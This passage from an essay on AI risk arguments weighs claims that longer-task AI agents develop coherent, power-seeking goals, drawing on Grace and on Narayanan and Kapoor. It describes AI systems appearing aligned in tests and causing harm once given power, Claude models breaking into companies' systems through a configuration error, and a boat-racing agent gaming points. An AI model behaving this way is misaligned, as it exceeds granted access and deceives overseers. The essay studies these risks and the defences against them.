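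Some people defend premise 4 directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that arguments about AI risk rest on a hidden assumption that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter under *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that this is a carefully argued conclusion. The commenter argues that even an AI with complicated values would behave this way if some of its values were satisfied sooner than others, because it would devote almost all its resources to whichever value takes longest to satisfy.

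For example, suppose an AI divides resources between two things it values, spending *x* on the first and *y* on the second, and its utility is

*u* = (1 − e^(−*x*)) + (1 − e^(−*y*/100))

Each part can add at most 1, but the second needs 100 times as many units to get equally close to that limit. If the AI puts *x* units into the first part and *y* into the second, it does best when one more unit would add the same amount to either part, which happens when *x* = ln 100 + *y*/100. With 10 units, it puts about 4.7 into the first and 5.3 into the second. With 1,000 units, it puts about 14 into the first and 986 into the second, so an observer might well think it had only one goal.

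The arithmetic is right, but it assumes one consistent utility function and one budget. It therefore explains what an agent with coherent goals might do with great power, but gives no reason to think that longer tasks produce such an agent. Agent B's aims would not add up like this, because its fair scoring cancels the gains from its slanted specifications.

Part of the alarming argument still holds, and it is worrying. Agents that complete longer tasks make fewer mistakes that cause the task to fail and keep to their task goals for longer, so a harmful aim of any kind is more likely to succeed if it needs to last no longer than the task. As customers assign longer tasks, this will apply to more harmful plans, including some that people assign deliberately.

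### Reliable work without a drive for control

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, keeps the two limits apart more carefully than most writers. Grace's target is the argument that companies will build "goal-directed" AI because it is useful, and that goal-directed AI will want to control everything. The reply runs as follows:

1. Companies want AI systems that can reliably bring about an objective.
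2. A system can do this without taking every effective opportunity to pursue the objective.
3. The drive to control everything comes from consistently taking such opportunities.
4. So the demand for useful systems may be met without that drive.

Grace calls systems of this kind "weak pseudo-agents". One example is a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy the house very reliably without tending to seek new ways of keeping it tidy or to make its own aims more consistent. At the other extreme, Grace imagines a thermostat so devoted to keeping a room at 68 degrees that it builds a mining empire to pay for improvements. Grace also suggests that the consistency of a system's evaluations and its tendency to make itself more coherent may be quite different properties, and that calling both "more agentic" hides the difference.

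The example is weak because a robot made of reflexes is dependable only in situations its designers foresaw, so it can't do the novel, years-long work that Gillen and Barnett have in mind. Today's language-model agents support premise 2 better, because they can devise new strategies for a task, and no one has shown that they pursue the same outcome from one task to the next. Such agents can still do harm. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems searched persistently for new ways to complete an assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no goal beyond that exercise.

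Grace describes what the world might look like if the objection is right. In one scenario, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E that transform an input, rather than systems that try to bring about an outcome. Agents are now in wide commercial use, so that hasn't happened. In another scenario, AI systems make strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits but don't aim to reorganise the universe for that purpose. This is closer to the present, though today's agents are less capable than the ones Grace describes.

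### Reliability as a condition for access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make reliability a brake on danger in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread slowly, like electricity, and that people can remain in control of it. Part of their case is a reply to the fear that an AI told to make paperclips might take over the world to make more of them:

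1. Before an organisation lets a system make important decisions, the system has to perform reliably in less important ones.
2. A system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense will fail those earlier tests.
3. So such a system won't get to make important decisions.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

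"Reliable" here can mean either executing dependably or pursuing the intended goal. Narayanan and Kapoor use the first meaning when they write about a "capability-reliability gap", as in whether a self-driving car handles rare situations safely. The paperclip robot may execute perfectly and still fail, because it aims at the wrong thing, or at the right thing without the limits its owners took for granted. Early tests will catch its fault only because the fault is obvious and appears everywhere. They could easily miss agent B's fault, which appears in only one kind of work.

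Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show how a system can pass early tests and fail later. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the test data. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected people to have. Neither failure needs a hidden aim to explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the examples to explain why organisations adopt AI slowly in risky areas, but the examples are also a reason not to rely on premise 2.

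Premise 1 describes how organisations ought to behave, and many do. But the Claude models gained access to real companies' systems through a configuration error, not because anyone decided to trust them. Good execution also removes this safeguard, because an agent with a long record of successful work is most likely to receive wider access, whatever its aims are in work it hasn't yet done.

Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor do treat the two limits separately. They distinguish accidents from misalignment, in which a system works as designed but the design doesn't match what people intended. They also accept that a system might appear aligned during testing and cause harm once it has more power. They consider this an important but ordinary engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect the things it might attack.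 These defences don't depend on the agent executing unreliably, so they could still work against a more skilful agent, although it would be harder to catch.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more directly on poor execution when they discuss agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period. A well-known example is a boat-racing program that circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world situations. That was a reasonable view of the boat, whose fixed aim led it to do something useless. It is less reassuring about an agent that can complete a week of skilled work, because a fixed aim doesn't stop an agent from being effective if it is also good at finding ways to achieve that aim.

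Organisations could limit the danger from AI agents more effectively if they tested for unreliable execution and incoherent goals separately. Before giving an agent access to important work, they would have to make it repeat the same job, and also vary the kind of work, its length and what the agent could gain from cheating.
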